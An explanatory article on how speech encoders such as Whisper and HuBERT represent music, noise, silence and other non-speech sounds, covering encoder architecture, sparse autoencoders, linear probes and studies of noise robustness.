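# How speech encoders represent music, noise, silence and other non-speech sounds

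## What is a speech encoder, and what is a feature inside one?

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). In a speech recogniser, a second part, the decoder, turns those vectors into words. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a widely used recogniser with this design.

Whisper's developers trained it to transcribe speech. Real recordings also contain music, traffic, barking dogs, laughter, coughing, breathing and silence. The encoder turns these non-speech sounds into vectors too, although transcripts mostly leave them out. Researchers have examined the vectors inside Whisper and similar models to find out what information they contain about such sounds, and whether any of it affects the transcript.

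### A dog bark's path through Whisper

Suppose someone gives Whisper a five-second clip of a dog barking. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the model on 680,000 hours of internet audio cut into 30-second segments, and the encoder always takes an input of that length. At 16,000 samples per second, the clip has 80,000 samples and a full segment has 480,000. OpenAI's code adds zeros after the end of the clip to fill the segment, as Mintlify's *pad or trim* documents, so five sixths of the input is digital silence.

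The code also converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Radford and colleagues used 80 bands, a window of 25 milliseconds and a step of 10 milliseconds, so a segment becomes 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. The bark takes up the first 500. (The later large-v3 model has 128 bands, according to *Voxtral* (2025), which describes a speech-and-text model built on its encoder.)

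Two small convolutional layers come next. Each combines three neighbouring columns at a time, and the second moves forward two columns per step, which halves the count. The result is 1,500 frames, one for every 20 milliseconds, and 250 of them belong to the dog. Each frame draws on more than 20 milliseconds of audio, because the two layers together combine five spectrogram columns. Each column covers a 25-millisecond window, and the windows start 10 milliseconds apart, so five of them span 65 milliseconds. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the same figure for Whisper. Neighbouring frames therefore share most of their audio before they reach the main part of the encoder.

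That main part is a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, through which a frame takes in information from other frames, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each frame separately. The number of frames stays at 1,500, but their contents mix. Cho and colleagues tested this by discarding frames. On LibriTTS, a collection of clean read speech, Whisper large had a word error rate of 4.31%, meaning the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken. Keeping only every third frame after the last block raised the rate to just 4.69%, while doing so before the first block raised it to 16.20%. The blocks had evidently spread the information needed for transcription over neighbouring frames. So if something in the encoder responds at the frame for second 2.00, the sound that caused the response may be slightly earlier or later.

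The decoder is another stack of transformer blocks. It produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using all 1,500 frames at each step. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid (2023) showed how closely the words depend on particular frames. Reid took a clip that opened with the words "hot ones" and replaced the first 50 frames, one second of audio, with frames computed from padding. The transcript lost those two words and kept the rest.

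Before predicting any words, the decoder predicts either which of 99 languages the segment contains or a special token meaning that it contains no speech. The probability of that special token is the no-speech probability, and it should be high for the dog. Radford and colleagues kept some segments without speech in the training data so that the model would learn to recognize them, but they found that the no-speech probability alone did not identify them reliably. They combined it with the decoder's confidence in its text. Whisper's code skips a segment when the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability under about 37% per token. If the decoder gives its tokens higher probabilities than that, Whisper can output a hallucination, which is fluent text that nobody said, for the barking dog even when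 the no-speech probability is high.

### HuBERT, an encoder without a decoder

Several of the studies compare Whisper with HuBERT, a model that learns from audio alone, without text. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) passes the raw waveform through seven convolutional layers, which also give one frame every 20 milliseconds, and then through transformer blocks much like Whisper's. Its training task is different. A clustering algorithm first sorts all frames of the training audio into 100 groups by the shape of their spectrum. Training then hides stretches of ten frames (200 milliseconds) at random places, and the model predicts the group of each hidden frame from the audio around it. A second round of training repeats this task with 500 groups, made by clustering the frames' vectors from the middle of the first-round model.

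HuBERT therefore produces neither a no-speech probability nor a transcript, unless someone adds an output layer and trains it further on transcribed speech. Its training data is also narrower. The base-size model learned from 960 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks, while Whisper learned from recordings made in many different places. (*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), a study that recurs below, gives HuBERT's training data as 60,000 hours, which is true of the larger versions, but its main results use the 960-hour checkpoint.) Any difference between the two models in how they represent a cough could come from the task or from the data, and comparing only these two models cannot separate the causes.

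### The residual stream and its neurons

Between blocks, each frame exists as a single running vector, the residual stream. A block does not replace this vector. It adds to it, in two steps:

x′ = x + attention(x, other frames)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP expands the vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each number separately, and shrinks the result back to the original width. A neuron is one coordinate of that wide middle layer. Radford and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues give the sizes of their models, which determine the number of neurons.

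| Model | Encoder blocks | Numbers per frame | Neurons per block | Parameters in whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 39 million |
| Whisper base | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 74 million |
| Whisper small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 244 million |
| Whisper medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 769 million |
| Whisper large | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1,550 million |
| HuBERT base | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 95 million |

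Asking what a single unit responds to makes much more sense for a neuron in the MLP than for a coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Every layer reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the whole space and adjusting those matrices to match would change the coordinates but not the model's outputs, so nothing pushes any single coordinate to mean anything in particular. GELU breaks this symmetry inside the MLP because it acts on each neuron separately. In practice, common training algorithms can also favour certain coordinates of the residual stream, as Sadov (2024) notes in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*.

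To label a neuron, researchers usually run many clips through the model and listen to the moments when the neuron is most active. This can make the neuron seem more selective than it is. Reid did this for Whisper tiny with 10,000 two-second clips, and one neuron seemed to respond to a single speech sound. Reid also listened to weaker activations and found that the neuron responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different levels. Reid calls it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

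Whether "sh" and "j" are unrelated is debatable. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to many *unrelated* features, and Sadov, who repeated Reid's test, pointed out that these sounds all resemble a "j". A weak activation might simply mean a weak match. Sadov found better evidence of a problem in another neuron, which had both its strongest positive and its strongest negative values on "m". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher value means more "m".

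### Why one neuron may not mean one thing

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. "Feature" here means a property of the input, such as the presence of laughter, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. If laughter has direction d and strength 2, it adds 2d to the activation vector, and the other features present add their own contributions. Elhage and colleagues concede that features are hard to define satisfactorily. Defining them as properties people can understand would exclude any that a model detects but people have no concept for. Their loose definition is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

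In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

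Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. In a pentagon the angle between neighbours is 72 degrees, so a feature present at strength 1 also shows up at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A nonlinear function can filter out these small false signals as long as few features are present at once, which is more likely when the features are rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In an encoder that spends most of its time on speech, a sneeze seems a good candidate to share dimensions with other features. This is an extrapolation, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far the results for their small networks carry over to real ones.

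### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that match no neuron, researchers need some other way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns them from examples. Its input x is the vector for one frame at one layer. As Aparin and colleagues write it, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is a long list of activation values, one per dictionary feature, and most of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions, plus a constant. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x, as measured by the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionary has more features than the vector has numbers;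 Aparin and colleagues, for instance, used 6,144 features for a vector of 768 numbers.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, a frame has only two numbers, x = (2.6, 0.8), the dictionary has three entries, and all constants are zero.

| Entry | Direction in W_dec | Weights in W_enc | W_enc x | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "laughter" | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 |
| "vowel" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
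| "door slam" | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.56 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which equals x exactly. This splits the frame into strong laughter, a weaker vowel and no door slam. You couldn't read this from either of the original numbers, because the 2.6 mixes laughter with vowel.

Good reconstruction alone does not guarantee a solution with so few active features. The activations 2.35, 1.75 and 1 rebuild the same frame just as exactly, but they include a door slam that is not in the audio. The method therefore also has to favour solutions with few active features, and there are two common ways to do this.

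An L1 autoencoder adds a penalty to the loss, λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …), where λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty is 3λ for the tidy answer and 5.1λ for the untidy one, so training moves towards the tidy one. A Top-k autoencoder doesn't need the penalty, because it keeps the k largest activations in each frame and sets the others to zero. With k = 2 the toy frame is reconstructed correctly, but with k = 1 only laughter stays active, the reconstruction is (2, 0), and the loss is 1. Aparin and colleagues used a variant called Batch-Top-k, which fixes the average number of active entries over many frames, so complicated frames can have more than simple ones. In Sadov's experience, L1 autoencoders reconstruct Whisper's activations more accurately, while Top-k autoencoders train more stably. Sadov's Top-k autoencoder for Whisper tiny also had many dead entries, which never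 became active.

People add names like those in the toy table afterwards. An autoencoder receives no labels, so it may learn a feature that responds to both laughter and a dog's yelp rather than to laughter alone. Such a feature is polysemantic, as neurons can be. Researchers label dictionary features and neurons in much the same way, by listening to the clips that activate them most.

### Linear probes, and three claims to keep apart

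A researcher who already knows which sound to look for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. In a typical example, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023, *Whisper-AT*) ran recordings of 50 kinds of environmental sound through Whisper large and trained a separate probe on each of its 32 layers to name the sound. Each probe takes x̄, the average of a recording's frame vectors at that layer, computes 50 scores, W x̄ + b, and picks the highest. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy well above that means that the layer contains information about the sound that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

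A successful probe for dog barks would show that the encoder contains information about them. People easily read more into such a result, but two stronger claims need separate tests.

One claim is that a single feature carries the information. A probe on Whisper large uses 1,280 numbers at once, so it can succeed even if each number carries only a little of the information. To show that one dictionary feature carries barking, a researcher has to find a feature whose activation alone, compared with a threshold, separates barks from everything else. Aparin and colleagues ran searches of this kind for labels such as laughter. They also tested groups of features in two ways. In top-k probing, they kept only the k most informative features and checked whether a classifier still worked, which shows whether those features are enough. In unlearning, they deleted the same features and kept the rest,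 which shows whether the classifier can work without them. The classifier can work in both tests for the same sound if the encoder stores the information in more than one place.

Only an intervention can test the other claim, that the model uses the information. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs, which is known as steering, and observes the effect on the output. In the toy example, setting "laughter" to zero would turn the frame into (0.6, 0.8), and the later layers would continue from there. Sadov did this with a dictionary feature of Whisper tiny that responds to "th". With the feature turned down, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. A bark has no obvious place in a transcript, so for non-speech sounds researchers have to look for subtler effects, such as a shift in the no-speech probability or a change in the number of errors. If pushing an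 activation far beyond its normal range disturbs the transcript, the decoder is sensitive to that direction but may make little use of it at ordinary strengths.

### The recordings

The same few collections of audio supply most of the evidence. The hours are those that Aparin and colleagues list.

- ESC-50 has 2,000 environmental recordings of five seconds each, in 50 classes.
- AudioSet has over two million ten-second clips from YouTube, with labels from a set of 527 sounds.
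- FSD50K has 108 hours of sound events with labels that people assigned.
- MUSAN has 112 hours of music, speech and noise.
- WHAM! has 58 hours of background noise, which its makers collected for research on separating voices in noisy places.
- VocalSound has 18 hours of human vocal sounds such as laughter and coughing.
- LibriSpeech has 960 hours of English audiobook readings and is the standard source of clean speech.

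The labels in ESC-50 and AudioSet apply to whole clips of five or ten seconds. A label can show that a dog barks somewhere in the clip but not in which frames, so researchers who want to say when a feature responds have to listen to the clips or inspect their spectrograms. MUSAN includes some speech, which researchers have to leave out when they use the dataset to test how Whisper handles non-speech audio.

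## How much does the encoder retain about sounds it does not transcribe?

Whisper's encoder retains enough information about everyday sounds for a linear probe to name most of them. The main evidence comes from Gong and colleagues' probes on the 32 layers of Whisper large. Using the last layer alone, they classified 87.0% of ESC-50 clips correctly, even though Whisper's developers had trained it only on transcripts, without sound labels.

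### Sound information at different depths

Gong and colleagues ran the same test on other speech encoders, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, another model that learns from audio without text. In all of them, probe accuracy fell in the deeper layers, which suggests that those layers represent mainly speech and lose information about background sound. Whisper showed no such decline. Its decoder receives only the output of the encoder's last layer, so information about a siren can affect the transcript only if it survives to that layer. Information that a probe finds there is at least available to the decoder.

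Gong and colleagues found that the layer with the best F1 score varied across the 50 sound classes in ESC-50. The F1 score combines how many of a class's clips a probe finds with how many of its guesses are right. However, each class has only 40 clips, so a single clip changes the share found by 2.5 percentage points. Because the scores are slightly noisy, the best of the 32 layers would vary from class to class even if most layers were equally good. Another result in the same paper suggests that any real differences between classes have little effect. A classifier that could mix the layers differently for each class reached 91.1%, while one that used the same mix for all classes reached 91.0%.

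### Bigger classifiers find more

Those two figures come from larger classifiers than the linear probe. The simplest classifier in Gong and colleagues' comparison averages the last layer's vectors over time and applies a linear layer. The next one first takes a learned weighted average of all the layers. The most elaborate, a small time-and-layer transformer, uses attention to pick out the moments and layers that matter for a given sound. The encoders' weights stayed fixed throughout.

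| Encoder | Classifier on top | ESC-50 accuracy (%) | AudioSet, 20K training set (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | Last layer, linear | 87.0 | 20.6 |
| Whisper large | Weighted average of layers, linear | 90.2 | 25.7 |
| Whisper large | Time-and-layer transformer | 91.7 | 32.8 |
| HuBERT X-Large | Weighted average of layers, linear | 82.2 | 18.5 |
| HuBERT X-Large | Time-and-layer transformer | 83.6 | 20.2 |
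| wav2vec2-Large-Robust | Weighted average of layers, linear | 78.5 | 18.1 |
| wav2vec2-Large-Robust | Time-and-layer transformer | 82.8 | 20.2 |
| AST (a dedicated sound tagger) | None; whole network trained on the task | 88.8 | 34.7 |

HuBERT X-Large was trained on audiobooks, which rarely contain sounds like dogs or chainsaws, yet a linear classifier using its features still identifies the correct sound in 82.2% of the 2,000 ESC-50 clips. The same kind of classifier reaches 90.2% with Whisper. Whisper is therefore not the only encoder that retains information about non-speech sounds, and retaining it doesn't require training on noisy internet audio.

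Whisper's lead over HuBERT is clearer on AudioSet, at about 7 points with the weighted average and about 13 with the transformer, so a better classifier helps Whisper much more than it helps HuBERT. Model size does not explain the lead, because Gong and colleagues found that even Whisper base, with 74 million parameters, tags AudioSet clips better than HuBERT X-Large, with 964 million.

### How rich is the information?

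AudioSet is harder than ESC-50 because a clip can contain several of 527 sounds at once. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), measures how well a classifier ranks the clips for each label. If only two clips contain a harmonica and the classifier ranks them first and fourth for that label, precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the label's average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean over all labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

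On the 527 overlapping sound classes, a linear layer on Whisper's last layer scores 20.6, against 34.7 for AST. Most of this gap closes without any change to Whisper. Averaging over all layers adds about 5 points, and a transformer that can attend to particular moments adds another 6. A version that attends over both time and layers reaches 32.8, 1.9 points below AST. Whisper therefore computes much of the information that the linear layer misses, but the last layer doesn't hold it in a form that a time average and a weighted sum can extract.

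More labelled data did not help the simplest classifier, which uses only the last layer. When Gong and colleagues trained on the full set of about two million clips instead of about 20,000, its score went from 20.6 to 20.3. The weighted average rose from 25.7 to 32.4, and the time-and-layer transformer from 32.8 to 41.5. AST reached 45.9 with the same extra data.

A larger classifier's success shows less than a linear probe's about how the encoder organises information. The time-and-layer transformer has 7 million parameters of its own, trained on labelled sounds, and it may compute distinctions that the encoder leaves implicit. It could therefore succeed even if no direction in the encoder's activations represented "harmonica". Its success still shows that the information is present, because the classifier cannot add information about the clip.

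### Would any encoder do as well?

It is unclear how much of the 87.0% comes from Whisper's training. Some sounds differ so much in their spectrum that a classifier could separate them without a trained speech model, and even a network with random weights can produce useful features. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of Whisper's encoder and on the plain spectrogram would control for these possibilities, but Gong and colleagues reported neither result.

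A single linear layer on Whisper's output does about as well on ESC-50 as a whole network trained from scratch on only the 1,600 clips in each of the dataset's training runs. *AST* (2021), the paper that introduced the tagger, gives 86.5% as the best result at the time for such a network, and 94.7% for networks first trained on AudioSet.

The architecture alone does not guarantee a high score either. A results table on Hugging Face compares base-size speech encoders with frozen weights on ESC-50. HuBERT reaches 58.9%, WavLM 49.9%, wav2vec 2.0 45.7% and data2vec only 23.6%. All four are transformer encoders trained on unlabelled speech, and they differ mainly in their training tasks, so the training task evidently affects how much a classifier can extract. The data2vec result cannot replace the missing control, an untrained network with random weights, because data2vec's training may have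 removed information that a random network would have passed on.

### Why newer Whisper versions seem to score lower

Some later results for Whisper are far below 87.0%. In *Whisper-AuT* (2026), Qiu, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the averaged output of Whisper large-v3 and got 54.5% on ESC-50. In *MiDashengLM* (2025), Xiaomi's MiLM Plus team got 62.5% from the same model with a small trained layer. A newer version of Whisper, trained for the same purpose, seems unlikely to have lost a third of its information about sounds.

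Padding may explain part of the difference. An ESC-50 clip fills only 250 of Whisper's 1,500 frames. If a researcher averages over all 1,500, the result is

x̄ = (1/6) × average of the clip's frames + (5/6) × average of the padding frames

If the padding frames look much the same for every clip, including them in the average shrinks the differences between clips to a sixth of their size. A linear layer can compensate with larger weights, but it may not learn them in a short training run. Gong and colleagues used 500 frames for a ten-second clip, which cover all of the audio and none of the padding. Qiu and colleagues describe averaging the encoder's output but do not mention leaving out the padding.

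Two of Qiu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On GTZAN, a collection of 30-second music clips that need no padding, the same kind of probe sorted clips into ten genres with 81.0% accuracy. On Speech Commands, which consists of one-second recordings of single words, it reached only 87.6% with 12 classes. Whisper can transcribe such words, so its encoder must represent them well, and the probe probably underestimated how much information the encoder retained. However, nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differ in Whisper version, training settings and data split.

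Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Qiu and colleagues trained Whisper large-v3 further on about 20 million samples (80% speech, 10% environmental sounds and 10% music), using written descriptions as the targets for the non-speech samples. The same probe then reached 77.5% accuracy on ESC-50 (environmental sounds), 86.0% on GTZAN (music) and 88.3% on Speech Commands (spoken words). The original encoder therefore had considerable room for improvement on environmental sounds, and the extra training did not reduce the probe's accuracy on spoken words.

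*X-ARES* (Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of audio encoders, uses nearest neighbours as a second test, which trains nothing and gives a clip the label of the training clips whose vectors are closest to its own. In early results on the benchmark's PyPI page, *eXtensive Audio Representation and Evaluation Suite*, Whisper scored 61.4% on ESC-50 with a trained layer but only 19.1% with nearest neighbours. Dasheng, an encoder for general audio, scored 86.9% and 62.1%. A trained layer can find a direction in Whisper's space that separates rain from other sounds, but two recordings of rain need not be close together. Other properties of the recordings, and perhaps the padding, have more influence on which vectors are close.

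### Coughs, instruments and notes

How much a probe can extract depends heavily on the kind of sound. The MiLM Plus team compared Whisper large-v3 with an encoder it had built from Dasheng and trained on captions covering speech, sounds and music together. The team kept both encoders fixed and trained a small layer on top of each.

| Task | Whisper large-v3 | Dasheng-based encoder |
|---|---|---|
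| VocalSound: laughter, coughing and other vocal sounds | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| UrbanSound8K: city sounds | 75.7 | 87.9 |
| GTZAN: music genres | 71.8 | 88.6 |
| NSynth: musical instruments | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| ESC-50: environmental sounds | 62.5 | 94.3 |
| FSD50K: sound events (mAP) | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| MAESTRO: piano notes (F1) | 0.0 | 54.5 |

Whisper nearly matches the general encoder on human vocal sounds but is far behind it on environmental sounds. This makes sense because Whisper learned from recordings of people, and laughs and coughs come from the same vocal tract as speech and often occur next to it. VocalSound has only six classes, which makes a high score easier, but the comparison with audio codecs below shows that not every encoder does well on it.

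The MAESTRO task is to identify which of 88 piano notes are sounding in each second. An F1 score of exactly zero means that the classifier did not identify any note correctly. It may have learned to answer "no note" every time, since most notes are silent at any moment. The result shows that this simple layer did not learn to extract notes, but a different classifier might be able to.

A model can also preserve a sound in great detail and still do badly on a probe. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper tiny and small with three neural audio codecs, which compress audio and then rebuild the waveform. A codec has to preserve the details of a cough to reproduce it, yet linear probes identified VocalSound classes with 83% accuracy from Whisper tiny and 55% from EnCodec, the best of the three codecs on this task. Both encoders have about 8 million parameters.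 On ESC-10, a smaller set of environmental sounds, Whisper tiny scored 93% and EnCodec 76%. On TAU, a set of recordings of urban surroundings, they scored 58% and 59%.

Jo and colleagues stress that low linear-probe scores do not mean that codecs lack acoustic detail. A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum of a vector's values can separate the classes a researcher has chosen. Whisper scores well because its vectors separate coughs from sneezes, even though it may have discarded details needed to rebuild a particular cough.

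### Noise, echo and sound quality around speech

Most non-speech sound that reaches a recogniser comes mixed with speech. The ESC-50 probes do not cover this case, because their clips contain the sound alone. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained probes on Whisper large-v3 to distinguish clean from noisy speech. The best probe, at layer 27, was right 90.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

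The probes may not have detected noise. Glazer and colleagues used LibriSpeech's division of recordings into "clean" and "other", and "other" includes speech that is hard to transcribe for any reason, such as an unfamiliar accent. In a separate test with four accents, their probes identified the speaker's accent with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22, so the noise probe could have relied partly on accents. A better test would use a measured signal-to-noise ratio, as *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) does in its layer-by-layer probes of other recognisers.

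Whisper's encoder evidently retains information about reverberation, as do the other encoders tested alongside it. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses linear probes to estimate reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels in a room. Each probe predicts this time from a weighted sum of an encoder's output. The probe on Whisper explained 94% of the variation in reverberation time (R² = 0.94). Every encoder in the comparison reached at least 0.87, including VGGish, an older general-audio network.

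Listeners' ratings of sound quality reflect the combined effects of noise, echo, distortion and dropouts. In *WhiSQA*, Close, Hong and colleagues (2025) predicted such ratings for speech recordings from a weighted sum of Whisper small's encoder layers. The rank correlation is 1 when the predictions put the recordings in the same order as the listeners do. It averaged 0.92 over three test sets, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier system with the same training data.

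This shows that Whisper's encoder preserves what listeners notice about a recording, though perhaps not in a simple form, because the predictor contains four transformer layers of its own. Whisper's advantage over other speech encoders also seems small. An earlier predictor, whose design Close and colleagues adapted, uses XLS-R, a speech encoder that learned without transcripts. With the same training data, its correlations on the three test sets were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.89, against 0.91, 0.85 and 0.90 with Whisper. (The paper gives the earlier system's average as 0.82, but those three figures average 0.87.)

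### Language models that listen through Whisper

Developers of audio language models, which answer questions about recordings, rely on what the encoder retains about sounds it does not transcribe. Many connect Whisper's encoder to a language model through a small adapter that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. *MiDashengLM* lists Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and SALMONN among the systems built this way. SALMONN also has a second encoder, BEATs, for general audio.

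*Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives early evidence that the encoder passes on information that a transcript leaves out. It describes LTU-AS, which gives the language model LLaMA both Whisper's transcript and the output of Whisper's encoder layers, passed through the time-and-layer transformer. Whisper's weights stayed fixed. LTU-AS named 80.8% of ESC-50 sounds correctly with both inputs, 81.9% with the encoder's vectors alone and 7.7% with the transcript alone. For music genres on GTZAN, the figures were 50.3%, 48.2% and 21.5%, in the same order. The transcript helps a little more with music, presumably because it can contain lyrics.

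An encoder with broader training does better still. In *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*, Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected each team's frozen encoder to the same small language model and trained the connection. An entry that listed Whisper as its only pretrained encoder scored 72.0% on ESC-50. The three leading teams scored between 91.3% and 92.3%, using encoders taken from audio language models such as Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which had already been trained on varied audio and text. The gap was much smaller on VocalSound, where the Whisper entry scored 91.2% and the leading teams about 94%. As in the MiLM Plus comparison, Whisper comes closest to the leaders on sounds that people make with their voices.

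Even when a language model receives the encoder's information about a sound, its answers may not reflect it. Jo and colleagues connected Whisper small to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. They asked it multiple-choice questions about sounds and compared its answers with the results of linear probes on the encoder.

| Task | Probe on Whisper small (%) | Language model's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VocalSound | 88 | 52 |
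| ESC-10 | 95 | 50 |
| GTZAN | 84 | 15 |
| NSynth | 97 | 14 |

Probes could still recover the information from the language model's last layer. For some sounds, the model clearly used it. Adding the audio raised accuracy by 27 to 74 percentage points on tasks about emotion, spoken digits and vocal sounds, compared with asking the same question without a recording. On the music datasets GTZAN and NSynth, it made almost no difference or lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that Jo and colleagues had trained the connection on transcription, emotions and descriptions of environmental sounds, with no separate music task.

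Jo and colleagues then froze everything except the part of the output matrix that produces the answer letters, and trained those 10,000 to 26,000 numbers on each task. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. They conclude that the main obstacle was turning the model's internal vectors into an answer. However, training a few rows of a matrix to turn a vector into one score per answer is nearly the same as training a linear probe. The experiment therefore confirms that the information was present and that connecting it to an answer takes little training, but it does not show that the model was using the information before that training.

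## Why would a model trained to transcribe words represent other sounds?

A transcript of a conversation in the rain does not include the rain, so it is not obvious why a model trained to produce transcripts would represent it. One explanation is that Whisper uses background sound to interpret the speech. Another is that its training text includes subtitle notes for sounds, such as "[MUSIC]" or "(laughter)". The encoder may also keep acoustic detail because nothing in training removes it. More than one explanation could be true, and the explanation may differ between sounds such as laughter and rain.

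### Does Whisper use the noise to interpret the speech?

Researchers who want a recogniser to cope with noise often aim for a noise-invariant encoder, whose output is nearly the same with and without background sound:

encoder(speech + rain) ≈ encoder(speech)

Whisper's encoder does not seem to work this way, since a probe on its last layer can identify most environmental sounds. Yet Whisper copes well with noise. When Gong and colleagues mixed LibriSpeech recordings with ESC-50 sounds, Whisper's word error rate rose less than that of the other recognisers they tested. Radford and colleagues had earlier compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech. Many made fewer errors than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them made more when the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than added pub noise.

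Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper identifies the background sound and then takes it into account when transcribing the speech (the noise-conditioning hypothesis). For example, a hiss in a café recording could be an "s" or an espresso machine, and a recogniser that has detected the machine can discount the hiss. In an older method called noise-aware training, engineers give the recogniser information about the noise. Gong and colleagues think Whisper learned to infer this information from its varied training data.

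They tested the idea by comparing the 50 sound classes in ESC-50. For each class, they measured how much Whisper's word error rate rose when they made the sound louder, going from a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB to one of −10 dB. This ratio is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

so the speech has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB, and the noise has 10 times the power of the speech at −10 dB. They then compared this rise with the F1 score of a linear probe on the encoder's last layer, which shows how well the probe recognises the class.

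Whisper tended to be more robust to the sounds that the probe recognised better. Few sound classes had both a low F1 score and a small rise in transcription errors. Most exceptions were sounds that the probe recognised easily but that still caused many transcription errors. Gong and colleagues expected these exceptions because some sounds overlap so heavily with speech that no speech recogniser could transcribe the words accurately. They therefore call recognisability a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness.

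### Why the correlation does not show use

The pattern in the scatter plot doesn't justify the word "necessary". If some property of a sound makes it both easy to recognise and unlikely to disrupt transcription, the same pattern would appear even if Whisper made no use of recognising the sound.

The share of time a sound is active could be such a property. A ticking clock leaves most of the speech untouched, and its regular rhythm may also make it easy for a probe to identify. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) added seven sounds to recordings and measured the damage on four tasks, including speech recognition, using eight frozen encoders, two of them from Whisper. Sounds that were active for more of the time generally did more damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. This explains part of the difference in damage between sounds without reference to whether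 the encoders recognise them, although nobody seems to have checked whether it also explains the F1 scores.

How researchers measure noise level also matters. If they average the noise power over a whole clip, including the gaps between ticks, the ticks have to be louder to reach the same nominal level. The difference was 10 to 22 dB for the intermittent sounds that Kovalev and Manocha generated. Gong and colleagues do not say how they measured noise level, and the choice could change which classes of sound look robust.

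The class-by-class test also gave the probe each sound alone, so it did not measure whether Whisper can identify a sound while someone is talking over it. That is harder than identifying the sound alone, and noise conditioning requires it.

Gong and colleagues found the same correlation across models. Larger versions of Whisper are both more robust to noise and better at tagging sounds, and even Whisper base beats HuBERT X-Large on both. But larger models are better at most things, and Whisper's training data differs from HuBERT's in many ways. Radford and colleagues suspect that part of Whisper's robustness comes from its decoder, which has learned what words are likely to follow one another. The decoder could fill in a word masked by a siren without any information about sirens. Radford and colleagues did not determine how much of the robustness comes from the encoder.

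### A recogniser can ignore what its encoder retains

A recogniser could also be robust because later layers ignore the background information that the encoder retains. Kovalev and Manocha explain this with a linear score, g(e) = wᵀe + b, where e is the encoder's output and w holds the weights applied to it. If added rain changes the output from e to e′, the score changes by wᵀ(e′ − e). If w = (1, 0), rain that adds (0, 5) to the output has no effect on the score, although a probe could easily detect it. Rain that adds only (0.5, 0) changes the score by 0.5. The encoder can therefore represent rain strongly without making transcription better or worse.

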